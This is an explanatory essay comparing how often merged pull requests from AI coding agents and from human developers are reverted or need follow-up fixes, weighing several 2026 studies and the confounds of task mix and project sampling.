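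*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) measured reverts of individual commits. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted merged pull requests that needed a follow-up fix within 30 days. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each later change fixed the earlier one, and people who checked a sample of the fixes the model identified agreed with 90% of them.

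| What the study counted | Agent | Agent's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a revert within 90 days | OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Reverted commits | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Pull requests with a follow-up fix within 30 days | Five agents together | 3.68% | 2.34% |

The human rates alone range from 0.90% to 11.5%, so the definitions matter. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to that file for mentions of a revert. Some of the commits found this way may have undone a different change to the file, which could help explain why these rates are so high.

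Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of follow-up fixes, 5.5%, in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues', even though both studies drew on the same public dataset, AIDev. Projects may prefer to repair Codex's mistakes rather than undo its changes. Codex itself opened 59% of the pull requests that fixed its earlier work. A study that counts only reverts or only follow-up fixes will therefore miss some of the corrections to an agent's work.

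The human and agent samples also cover different sets of projects. Kraishan's human sample came from 810 projects that agents had also worked on. Those projects contained 9,750 agent pull requests in all, but the revert rate for Codex alone covers 17,756, so at least 45% of the Codex pull requests came from projects with no human baseline. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same projects and found that the odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). This comparison is better evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the agents were worse at the same work.

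Agents and people do different kinds of work even within a project. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' pull requests leaned more towards documentation and tests, while people did more work on build systems and routine chores. This difference could produce a gap in revert rates without any difference in skill. Suppose projects revert 2% of documentation changes and 12% of new features, whoever writes them. If half of an agent's changes are documentation and the rest are features, its revert rate is 7%. If a tenth of a person's changes are documentation and the rest are features, that person's revert rate is 11%.

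This is hard to correct for because the apparent mix of tasks depends on how researchers find the agents' work. Khosravani and Mockus classified both the pull requests and the direct commits of one agent, Devin. New features made up 45% of the pull requests but only 21% of the direct commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the direct commits.

*Will It Survive?* (2026) measured how long merged code lasted before someone modified it. Lines written by agents were modified at 0.83 times the rate of lines written by people, when compared within the same projects and with each pull request given equal weight. The result varied with the agent, the merge date and the method of calculation. Long-lived code isn't necessarily correct. A developer may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has noticed a mistake in it.

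Rates of reverts and follow-up fixes do not measure hidden errors. They include an error only after someone has found it, and they also include working code that people reverted because their plans changed. To separate the quality of the fixes from the choice of tasks, a project could assign incoming bugs to people and agents at random, then test all the merged fixes the same way and follow them for several months.
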